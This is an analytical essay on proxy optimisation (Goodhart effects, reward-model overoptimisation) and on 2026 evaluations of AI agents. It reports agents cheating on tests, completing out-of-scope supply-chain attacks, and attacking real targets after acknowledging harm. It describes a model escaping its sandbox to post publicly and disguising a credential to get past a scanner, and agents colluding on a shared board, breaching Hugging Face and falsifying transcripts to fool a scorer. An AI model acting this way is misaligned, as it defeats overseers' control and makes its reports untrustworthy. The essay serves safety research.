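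Learning from failure makes an agent more likely to find a strategy that works in a given number of tries. If exactly one of 10,000 routes works, an agent that picks routes at random has a 63% chance of finding it in 10,000 tries, while an agent that never repeats a failed route is certain to find it.

Sharing a success has a larger effect. If the 1,000 agents work separately, about ten find the strategy. If they can pass messages, the first to find it can tell the rest. When every agent tries once per round, the first success comes after about ten rounds on average, and all 1,000 agents can then use the strategy for the remaining 90. Each agent's chance of having it by the end rises from 1% to nearly 100%, even though no agent has become better at searching.

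### Selecting on a noisy proxy

Searching harder also makes the winning score less trustworthy. Suppose the billing agent writes several versions of a program and keeps the one that scores highest. Each score is the version's true value plus an error. The true value and the error are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

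The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of ten standard normal draws averages 1.54, so the highest of ten scores averages 1.54 × √2 ≈ 2.18. True value and error vary equally, so on average each makes up half of the winning score, and the score overstates the winner's true value by 1.09. For the best of 1,000 versions, the winning score averages 4.58 and overstates the true value by 2.29. The extra search was still worthwhile, because the winner's true value also rose from 1.09 to 2.29.

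Rare but very large errors change this. Suppose instead that the tests measure 999 versions in 1,000 perfectly, while the remaining one exploits a bug that adds a random bonus of up to 1,000 points. Any version with the bonus will almost always win, whatever its true value, which averages 0.

| Versions tried | Winner's true value, normal errors | Winner's true value, rare large errors |
|---|---|---|
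| 10 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | about 0 |

When errors are occasionally large, searching through more versions improves results at first but eventually erases the gains. A developer who tried 10 versions and then 100 would see only improvement and might reasonably decide to try 10,000.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses the same basic model, in which a score is the goal plus an error. It finds only a very weak problem when the errors are normally distributed. But if the errors follow a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, then among the top scores, higher scores go with lower true values. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends this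 work to cases where the error and the goal are not independent. In the benign case, the goal has the heavier tail, so an extreme score usually reflects extreme quality and optimisation stays useful.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

These problems are named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation can break the relationship between a proxy and a goal.

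- **Regressional:** selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for its errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone.
- **Extremal:** selection pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, describe a model that learns to score answers from examples in which longer ones are always better, and keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping.
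- **Causal:** somebody changes the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal, as when a teacher raises students' marks without teaching them anything.
- **Adversarial:** somebody with different goals exploits the proxy. British authorities in colonial India supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to claim it.

The same act can be classified differently depending on who does it. Manheim and Garrabrant count the teacher's marks as causal only if the teacher also uses them to guide decisions. If a head teacher relies on the marks, the teacher is a separate party with their own incentives. An agent that edits its own tests is like the teacher in this second case, since its supervisor relies on the results.

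Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional effect unavoidable, whereas *Embedded Agency* calls it the easiest to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. Both are right. In the example with normal errors, someone who knows that half of a high score is error can halve the 4.58 and correctly expect 2.29. But halving every score doesn't change the order, so that person would still choose the same version and get the same result. Extremal effects are harder to correct, because nothing in the ordinary range of scores shows where the relationship will change.

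### Experiments on reward models

Developers often train chatbots to score well with a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answers they would prefer. The reward model is a proxy for people's judgement, so optimising too hard for its scores can make the answers worse. Measuring this decline directly would require an enormous number of human judgements.

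Gao and colleagues avoided that cost by using a large reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, to stand in for the humans. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its choices in 100,000 comparisons. They then optimised a chatbot's answers against a proxy model in two ways and checked how the gold model scored them. In best-of-*n*, the chatbot writes *n* answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training repeatedly adjusts the chatbot towards answers that the proxy scores highly.

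They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far the chatbot's distribution of answers has moved from where it began. For best-of-*n* it is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 5.9 when *n* is 1,000. Writing *d* for its square root, they found that the gold score *R* followed

*R* = *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n*, and
*R* = *d*(α − β ln *d*) for reinforcement learning.

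Here α describes the initial gain and β how quickly over-optimisation reduces it. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at *d* = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 answers.

The team chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to *n* = 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller β. More surprisingly, when the team replaced a 1.2-billion-parameter chatbot with a 6-billion-parameter one, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The more capable chatbot did not exploit the proxy faster, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

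Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual decline mainly to extremal effects. If the proxy's errors were normally distributed and independent of the goal, the gold score would rise whenever the proxy score did. They did not expect adversarial effects, because their models were not capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately. They warned that the curves might not hold for models that were.

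Rafailov and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) that over-optimisation also occurs in methods that train a chatbot directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4 judging the answers, the reinforcement-learning curve also fitted these methods. A quadratic curve in *d* fitted about equally well, so the evidence for a decline is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

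Gao and colleagues had no clear rule for how the amount of preference data affects the outcome. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the permitted KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln *M*, *K*).

The smaller of the two sets the limit. With too little data, extra optimisation gains nothing and risks exploiting the proxy's errors, so *K* should grow only as fast as ln *M*. In tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained between 95% and 99% of the variation in the peak gold score, although ln *M* alone did about as well for the smallest proxy models.

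More preference data lets developers optimise harder, but the benefit grows very slowly. Increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, multiplies √ln *M* by only 1.4.

### How much a designer would have to specify

When a search exploits a flaw in a proxy, the designers usually fix that flaw, as Ofria did. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) accept that designers can patch almost any failure they have identified, but argue that a complex environment has too many possible failures to list in advance.

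One example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass. An incompetent agent could not do this because it would struggle to get even one change accepted. In this example, the danger comes from the agent's competence, and random behaviour would be safe.

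They turn this into a lower bound on how much the designer must tell the agent about what people want:

bits needed ≥ (1 / attainability) × (bits needed to pick out a safe outcome).

Attainability is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried. If that chance is one in a million, a single example of a safe outcome is almost useless, because the agent probably can't reach it. The designer needs about a million examples so that at least one is within reach.

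The size of the bound depends on the numbers assumed. In the simplest version of Marklund and colleagues' model, if one outcome in 1,000 is safe, attainability is one in a million, and the designer will settle for a safe result half the time, the bound is about 4 million bits. A choice between two options supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need to make at least 4 million such choices, which is a lot of work but not impossible. Marklund and colleagues reach an infeasible total by supposing that one safe outcome may take terabytes to describe and that the designer may need millions or billions of such outcomes.

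Marklund and colleagues also assume that knowing whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. In reality, someone who learns that blacking out one city is bad can infer that blacking out another is bad too. They recognise this limitation and extend the proof to groups of similar outcomes, but an agent in that version still learns nothing about one group from another. How far the result applies to real systems therefore depends on how well those systems generalise from what people have told them, which the theorem doesn't establish.

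Their last theorem is more encouraging. Under a mild condition, an AI with even a little information about people's preferences can produce better results than no AI, if the designer limits how hard it optimises. The theorem, which they call "Goldilocks' Law", shows that a suitable amount of optimisation exists but not how to find it.

### Whether anyone can locate the breaking point in advance

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can calculate whether the gap between what a general-purpose AI does and what its developers want will become harmful under strong optimisation. The gap exists because training never perfectly satisfies its stated objective, given finite models, data and computing time, and because that objective never captures exactly what the developers want. Whether the gap becomes harmful depends on how heavy its tail is compared with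 the goal's, meaning how likely each is to take extreme values. Calculating this requires a mathematical expression for the goal, and human preferences have none. They conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimisation.

Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the premise about tails rests on proofs for particular families of distributions. The step from "nobody can write the goal down" to "nobody can know the tail" also needs more support. The billing supervisor cannot write a formula for a correct migration, but she can inspect a migration and find its errors, and from enough inspections she could estimate how common large errors are.

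However, sampling is least effective at finding the rare errors that matter here. If she inspects 3,000 random results and finds no serious hidden error, she can be 95% confident only that such errors affect fewer than about 1 result in 1,000. Among 100,000 tries, about 100 could still contain one, and a search that selects for high scores will tend to select those tries.

Gao and colleagues predicted how their curve would behave, which shows that the breaking point can sometimes be located in advance. Aouad and colleagues go further by linking the right amount of optimisation to the amount of data. But both teams could use a gold model to find the peak. A company with a general-purpose agent has only people, who are slow and can miss things. It can still increase optimisation in small steps and stop when people's checks show a decline. This works without knowing the breaking point in advance,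 but only if the damage from going slightly too far is visible and reversible.

The claim by Maier and colleagues is persuasive if it means that nobody can guarantee where a general-purpose system will break, but too strong if it means that nobody can ever make a useful estimate. It also complicates their proposal to stop early enough to leave a safety margin, because nobody can tell how large the margin is if the breaking point is unknown.

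### Instrumental convergence

Some strategies are useful for so many goals that a search is likely to find them whatever its objective. This idea is called instrumental convergence, and the usual examples are gaining access, acquiring resources and staying in operation.

Access to the customer database helps the billing agent whether its task is to move records, issue refunds or write a report. More computing power lets it make more attempts at any task, which increases *n* in the repetition formula. Continuing to run keeps more outcomes possible. Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or continue, which leaves nine others possible. If its goal is equally likely to be any of the ten outcomes, continuing is better for nine of the ten possible goals.

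Maier and colleagues apply this to oversight. A control that restricts an agent removes some of its high-scoring options, so strong optimisation favours strategies that bypass the control. They note that some philosophers, including David Thorstad, dispute that instrumental convergence is inevitable.

The counting argument has weaknesses. Developers don't choose an agent's goals at random, and they can reward an agent for shutting down when told to. Acquiring things also takes time. Suppose the billing agent would need two hours to obtain an administrator's password that would then save it ten minutes a day. It would take 12 days to recover those two hours, so getting the password would waste time on a one-day migration but save a net three hours over a 30-day job. An agent therefore has more reason to acquire access and resources when its task is long.

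The agent may want the password only as a means of doing its work, not for its own sake. In principle, a supervisor could test this by giving the agent another way to do the same work. If the password was only a means, the agent should lose interest in it. Zhu makes this distinction about the agents that attacked the company Hugging Face during an OpenAI evaluation. In his account, they gained access, resources and freedom as means of solving test problems and "did not 'want power'". The distinction helps developers work out what to fix, but the password has been stolen in either case.

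Training could blur the distinction, though. If gaining access raises an agent's score on thousands of different tasks, training may strengthen a general habit of gaining it, and that habit could persist on tasks where access serves no purpose.

### Short-term reward or long-range goals

A separate dispute is whether training produces agents that accumulate power over months or years. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, said on the *80,000 Hours* podcast in June 2026 that developers were running reinforcement learning over episodes (complete attempts at a task) of a week at most. He therefore expected models to learn to "grab short-term reward" rather than develop the ambitious, long-range goals that would lead them to seek power. He did not rule out that training might accidentally produce deceptive models.

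The password example shows why the length of an episode matters. Over a seven-day episode, the agent spends 120 minutes getting the password and saves at most 70, so training discourages getting it. Over a 30-day episode, the agent saves 300 minutes, so training encourages it. Any gain after the episode ends earns no reward and does not directly influence what the agent learns.

But training episodes may be getting longer. In July 2026, OpenAI wrote that its long-running models may act on their own for hours, days or even weeks. If it also trains models on episodes that last several weeks, Shah's premise no longer holds and his prediction loses some support. However, OpenAI was describing how long the models may run, and its training episodes could be much shorter. Shah also limited his statement to current practice by saying "for now".

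Short episodes rule out only strategies that take a long time to produce a net benefit. If the agent could get the password in five minutes, doing so would produce a net benefit within a day, and training on one-day episodes would reward it. A model might also carry habits from short tasks into longer ones, and then the length of its training episodes would not limit how far ahead its behaviour has effects.

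Shah's prediction is reassuring about agents that accumulate power over a long period, but much less reassuring about agents that exploit a proxy. The billing agent might need only a few minutes to overwrite the old database so that all 200 tests pass, and a model that had learned to pursue short-term reward would have a strong incentive to do it.

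## Evidence on whether capable agents stay within their instructions

An agent's authorised scope is the actions and resources it is permitted to use for its task. Overwriting the old billing database would fall outside that scope even if all 200 tests then passed. In 2026 several organisations measured how often real agents leave their scope, and some compared more capable models with less capable ones. Their results conflict, partly because it is hard to separate what an agent can do from what it does against instructions.

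### How cheating changes a measure of capability

METR (2026), a research non-profit that tests AI models, tried in June to measure the capability of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Its usual measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* describes the test as over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

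Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one task, it got the expected answer from source code it was not supposed to see. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
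| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The same behaviour can give very different time horizons depending on how the tester counts cheating. Suppose a model makes twenty attempts at tasks that take a person sixteen hours, and it solves six properly, fails four and cheats on ten. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30% and its horizon is below sixteen hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80%, and if the tester discards those attempts, it is 60%. In both cases the horizon is above sixteen hours. Discarding the attempts also removes half the data here, and in METR's case it left several of the most informative long tasks with no data.

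METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. Based on other evidence, however, it judged that Sol was not significantly more capable than the best existing models, so the model with the highest cheating rate was not clearly the most capable. METR also notes that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how much a model cheats.

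Models other than Sol also cheat, and on tasks other than METR's. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of models' hacking ability.

### Attacks outside the authorised scope

AISI has also compared Sol with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Astra is much better at hacking. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which the models had to gain administrative control of the research systems on a simulated company network. Astra and the later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, and Sol succeeded in none. Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4. The network had no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, so the test is better evidence of how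 the models rank than of how secure real companies are.

That test measured what the models could do, while an earlier one, in September, examined whether they would stay in scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that AISI ran the models in a simulation with no connection to live systems and switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, AISI gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts to continue from. It then counted the runs in which the model completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside its scope, meaning that it slipped harmful code into software that other people rely on. Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

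Part of this difference may come from skill. If Sol and Astra both started such an attack in 30% of runs, but Sol finished one in five and Astra finished nearly all, their completion rates would be about 6% and 29%, even though they were equally inclined to leave their scope. GPT-5.5's zero could mean that it never tried or that it tried and failed. However, AISI reports that Astra also had a higher rate of unsanctioned attack activities in general, so skill is probably not the whole explanation.

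Astra often asked for permission before attacking, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. An automated reply told Astra to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Unlike in the off-switch game, no person made the decision, so the request gave no protection.

OpenAI's own tests rank the two models in the opposite order. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the security company Socket, quotes OpenAI's finding that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also describes Astra as breaking security and safety restrictions less often than Sol, but as harder to monitor.

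Instructions also matter a great deal. Socket reports that in earlier AISI tests, Astra attempted simulated supply-chain attacks in 60 of 499 runs (12%), but in only 2 of 500 (0.4%) when the instructions explicitly prohibited using the internet. That is a thirtyfold drop, whereas Astra's rate in the September test was less than five times Sol's. A clear prohibition may therefore reduce attempts more than a change of model. It doesn't eliminate them, and at 0.4% per run, the repetition formula gives a 98% chance of at least one attempt in 1,000 runs. In the September test, Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets after AISI had rewritten the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope.

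### Mythos 5 and the replayed attack

A third comparison arose by accident in July 2026, when AISI ran seven models 122 times on two simulated networks with real internet access, and some of the agents acted against real people and organisations. *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (Axios, 2026) reports 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by Sol. The researchers attributed all 19 to a few connected behaviours, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. The two models' counts can be compared as rates only if the models had the same number of runs.

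Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports follow-up results that AISI and Anthropic published on 23 October. Anthropic restarted the most serious run from a particular point in its transcript and let different models continue. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, and three other models did so in between 0% and 13%. The follow-up was better controlled than the original incident because it held the situation fixed. But Mythos 5 was continuing its own earlier work, while the other models were taking over another model's, so their positions differed. Anthropic also replayed a situation in which Mythos 5 had already misbehaved, so the 83% is weak evidence of how often such situations arise.

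The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that AISI researchers repeatedly edited the summary of events to make clear to Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked as often as before. When the researchers asked whether going ahead would cause harm, it often agreed that it would, and then went ahead. In other cases it wrongly reasoned that the target was simulated. It never justified its actions by treating a simulated target as real.

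AISI calls this "motivated reasoning", and found it more often in Mythos 5 than in less capable models from the same company. Fluent explanations make a model easier to supervise only if they predict what it will do. In this case, Mythos 5 gave a sensible answer when asked about harm, but that answer did not predict its next action.

The comparisons of more and less capable models line up as follows.

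| Test | Less capable | More capable |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, completed out-of-scope attacks in simulation | GPT-5.5: 0%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 6.3% | GPT-6 Astra: 29.2% |
| OpenAI, went beyond the authorised target | GPT-5.6 Sol: 48% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |
| AISI, motivated reasoning | Earlier Anthropic models: less often | Mythos 5: more often |

### A model that kept trying for an hour

These tests involved hacking, where agents are told to break into something. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes similar behaviour in more ordinary research work. When earlier OpenAI models met a restriction in their environment, they would stop and return to the user. A new internal model, designed to work alone for very long periods, often kept trying.

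In one case, OpenAI gave a model a public benchmark that involves training a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a real improvement. Its instructions were to post results only to Slack, a messaging service, but it followed the benchmark's instructions, which asked participants to post on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The sandbox, a restricted environment meant to block outside access, initially prevented it from posting there. Earlier models had given up at this step, but this one searched for a weakness in the sandbox, found one after an hour and posted the result publicly.

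OpenAI quickly closed the posting, but other participants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cite it. This is an example of the timing inequality, because the disclosure became irreversible before anyone acted. The disclosure was harmless and arguably useful, but it would have caused harm if the model had posted customers' billing records.

A second case shows why checking each action can fail. The model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner detected a login credential and blocked the first attempt, the model disguised the credential to get it past the scanner, and openly stated this purpose in its reasoning and to the user. OpenAI argues that each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would approve. A supervisor who approves the billing agent's actions one at a time has the same problem,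 even if she reads every one carefully.

OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the observed failures. It also trained the model to remember its instructions over long runs, which the model had been doing poorly. It added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has looked at it, and it made sessions easier for users to inspect. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and, after several weeks, reported no serious circumvention.

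This is good evidence that developers can improve controllability without giving up a capable model. But a replay does not reproduce events exactly, and OpenAI drew its situations from failures it already knew about. OpenAI's list of low-severity misses also includes a command that would have killed every process the model was allowed to kill on a machine. The command did no damage only because it timed out, and the miss looks more severe if rated by the damage it would have done.

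OpenAI's tests before deployment had not caught the original problems. Anthropic had a similar experience with Mythos Preview, an earlier version of its model. Long runs are hard to test in a day, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that Anthropic ran a 24-hour review before wider internal use and that the most concerning behaviour emerged only afterwards, under monitoring.

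### The Hugging Face incident

The largest known case involved many agents at once. In July 2026, agents from an OpenAI evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what happened for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must attack a piece of software through one specified weakness. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation. About 95% of the agents that took part in the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, and the rest were copies of Sol.

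The benchmark's designers estimate that roughly 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible by mistake, because the specified weakness does not let anybody reach the target. An agent given one of these tasks can raise its score only by breaking its instructions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks.

While looking, the agents found traces of one another in a shared internal system and began using it as a message board. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files there. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, about 6% of them took part.

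The agents' main problem was the scorer, the program that marks each attempt. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks. But they had read the published paper on the benchmark and inferred from it that the scorer would examine the record of each run and reject any answer obtained in an unintended way. They spent days trying to defeat this check, which OpenAI had not implemented. They could have got perfect scores by submitting the answers they already had.

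They organised this work among themselves. One agent issued about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods, and agents receiving them often passed parts on to others. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempt because the result would help the rest. Dividing up the search and sacrificing attempts goes further than the sharing of a successful strategy considered earlier. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that no single agent of similar ability could have reached, though it never found a general way to cheat the scorer in the period they studied.

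The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project. Agents hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there that would reveal how the scorer worked. On 11 July the attack began to make progress, and about 700 agents joined it. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90% took part. In their written reasoning, they often recognised that the attack was out of scope and said they were joining because it would help the group. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer rather than steal answers, since many were already confident that their tasks were impossible. This fits Zhu's view that the agents sought access as a means to an end.

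The agents bypassed several restrictions and altered some records of what they had done. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (7%) contain falsified entries. All the falsified entries that the investigators found were small tests of the technique, and the agents said they were trying to fool the scorer, not people. The investigators saw no case in which an agent erased the record of something it had already done.

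An earlier group of agents had used the same shared system to exchange messages in June. On 6 July OpenAI replaced the system with a fresh copy, which wiped those messages but did not prevent agents from sending new ones, and new agents had resumed the practice within two days. A large group of agents ended abruptly on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish. Hugging Face stopped the rest on 13 July by cutting off their access, and some of them simply noted that their access had failed and that they would wait.

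### How far to trust the investigation

Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI limited their investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything they read dated from 7 July or later. The agreed scope excluded agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training, which dated back to May, and some agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. It also excluded the causes of the behaviour in training and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards. The investigators could not run the main model themselves. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but the investigators state that, except where noted in the report, it withheld nothing else important to their conclusions.

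The volume of material was a bigger problem. Most transcripts were many millions of tokens long. Even at two million each, 1,300 transcripts would come to about two billion words, and a person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need 65 years to read them. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents, spending about $400,000 of computing credit.

These analysts were copies of Sol, one of the two models under investigation. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one summary, an analyst failed to say plainly that an agent had disguised a malicious change as an innocent one. The investigators spot-checked what they could, but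 say they cannot rule out deliberate deception.

Some findings depend on this analysis more than others. The message count comes from a copy of the message board itself, and the investigators traced 100 randomly chosen messages to confirm that they had the transcripts of nearly all the agents involved. The account of motive depends much more on passages that AI analysts selected and interpreted. It's plausible, and quoted reasoning supports it, but it deserves less confidence than the counts.

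### METR's count of earlier incidents

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) studied agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, with all four companies taking part. The accompanying list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, scores each case on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its scope and on what it did to avoid detection. In 25 cases the agent did both to some degree. In five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. In none did it effectively disable monitors or erase evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all of them. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), an automatically generated summary and therefore a weaker source, gives the total number of cases as 44.

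A "rogue deployment" is a group of agents that keeps working on its own while nobody knows about it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the four companies' internal agents could have started a minimal one, and that they had a motive for doing so. The word "minimal" is important because an agent might be able to start a rogue deployment but not keep it going.

How worrying the 44 cases are depends on the number of runs, since 44 would be alarming among 1,000 runs and reassuring among ten million. A company that monitors its agents closely will also report more cases than one that doesn't, even if their agents behave identically. The list is most useful as a record of what kinds of behaviour occur. The falsified transcripts in July look like a more serious kind than any on the list, although they arose in an unusual setting with thousands of agents and a scorer to deceive.

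### Pauses and a shelved release

OpenAI stopped or delayed work on its models several times in the same summer. It paused the long-running model because of what the model had done. On 7 August it paused work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements, because recent tests had left the company unable to rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking ability, the top level on OpenAI's own scale (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also paused some of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks.

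GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a company acting on a test of whether a model stays within its authorised scope. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved its planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within that scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico connects the decision to the same kind of behaviour that AISI had found in Astra. Without the test results, outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor or whether OpenAI had raised its standard.

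These decisions are a coarse form of control, like the finance director's power to cancel the whole migration. They show that a developer can still withdraw a model when it knows of a problem. However, they came after the behaviour, and the model does no useful work while access is off.

### Whether flawed tests explain the behaviour

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objects that people had told the agents in these incidents to hack, and that the environments were flawed. Much of the record supports her. Roughly a third of the ExploitGym tasks were impossible. OpenAI notes that the agents in AISI's July test had internet access but no explicit instructions on how they could use it, and AISI named this as a possible cause. The programmer Simon Willison was surprised that AISI had given the agents open internet access. With that access and the classifiers off, he found it "entirely unsurprising"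 that they attacked real targets.

Four cases reviewed by Anthropic fit the same pattern. In these cases, its model Claude reached real systems during hacking evaluations. The evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. An agent that attacks a real company because its supervisors told it the company was simulated has made a factual mistake, which better information might well have prevented.

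But the objection doesn't explain all of the evidence. The agents were ordered to attack one program through one weakness, not to attack Hugging Face, and they often acknowledged the difference in their reasoning. When AISI corrected the false belief about simulation in its follow-up tests, Mythos 5 attacked just as often. OpenAI's long-running model left its sandbox during a task that had nothing to do with hacking, although its instructions did conflict. Flawed environments are also common outside laboratories. The billing agent may well encounter a test that cannot pass because somebody wrote it incorrectly, and the company would want the agent to report the fault and stop.

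The objection does show that the percentages don't carry over to other settings. A model that attacks out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs when it has a hacking task, a history of failure and no safeguards might do so extremely rarely while moving billing records. Anthropic's review gives some idea of how rare serious cases can be. An automatic scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude then read them and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. That is about one in 2.3 million of the flagged transcripts, provided Claude missed nothing.

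Developers' own assessments are reassuring in other ways. Anthropic says that its internal systems would have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour immediately. OpenAI reports that its new safeguards work and that Astra respects limits better than Sol. These companies know their models best, but they have a commercial interest in favourable results, and the independent test of Astra suggests the opposite. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 9 September to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, a more cautious position than the launch figures suggest.

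### Why the data do not give a general law

A general law would describe how capability alone affects controllability, but other things also differ in every one of these comparisons. Between Sol and Astra, OpenAI changed the training as well as the capability, and some of the new training targeted exactly the behaviour that testers measured. If Astra leaves its scope less often than Sol, greater capability may have helped, or the training may have outweighed a harmful effect of capability. If Astra leaves its scope more often, the training may have failed, or the test may have offered more opportunities to a model that is better at hacking.

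The number of models is also very small. Across AISI's three OpenAI models, the rate rises with capability from 0% to 6.3% to 29.2%. Three models can be ordered in six ways, so a rising pattern would appear one time in six even if capability had no influence. More runs would make each percentage more precise but would not solve this problem, because the relevant sample size is the number of models.

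Falling rates are also hard to interpret because testers count only the misbehaviour they detect. The observed rate is the true rate multiplied by the chance of detecting each case. If a model misbehaves in 10% of runs and monitors catch 80% of those, the observed rate is 8%. If its successor shows 2%, it may misbehave in only 2.5% of runs with equally good monitoring, or it may still misbehave in 10% while monitors catch only 20% of those. METR found Sol's overt misbehaviour partly reassuring because it suggested that monitors would also catch something worse. It would be more worried by a later model that showed much less, in case that model had learned to evade detection. Since Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, OpenAI's lower figures for Astra could mean either that it misbehaves less or that monitors miss more.

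Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, which AISI names as the main limitation of its September result. The bias could go either way, because a model might behave better when it detects the test, or worse when it concludes that no real person can be harmed.

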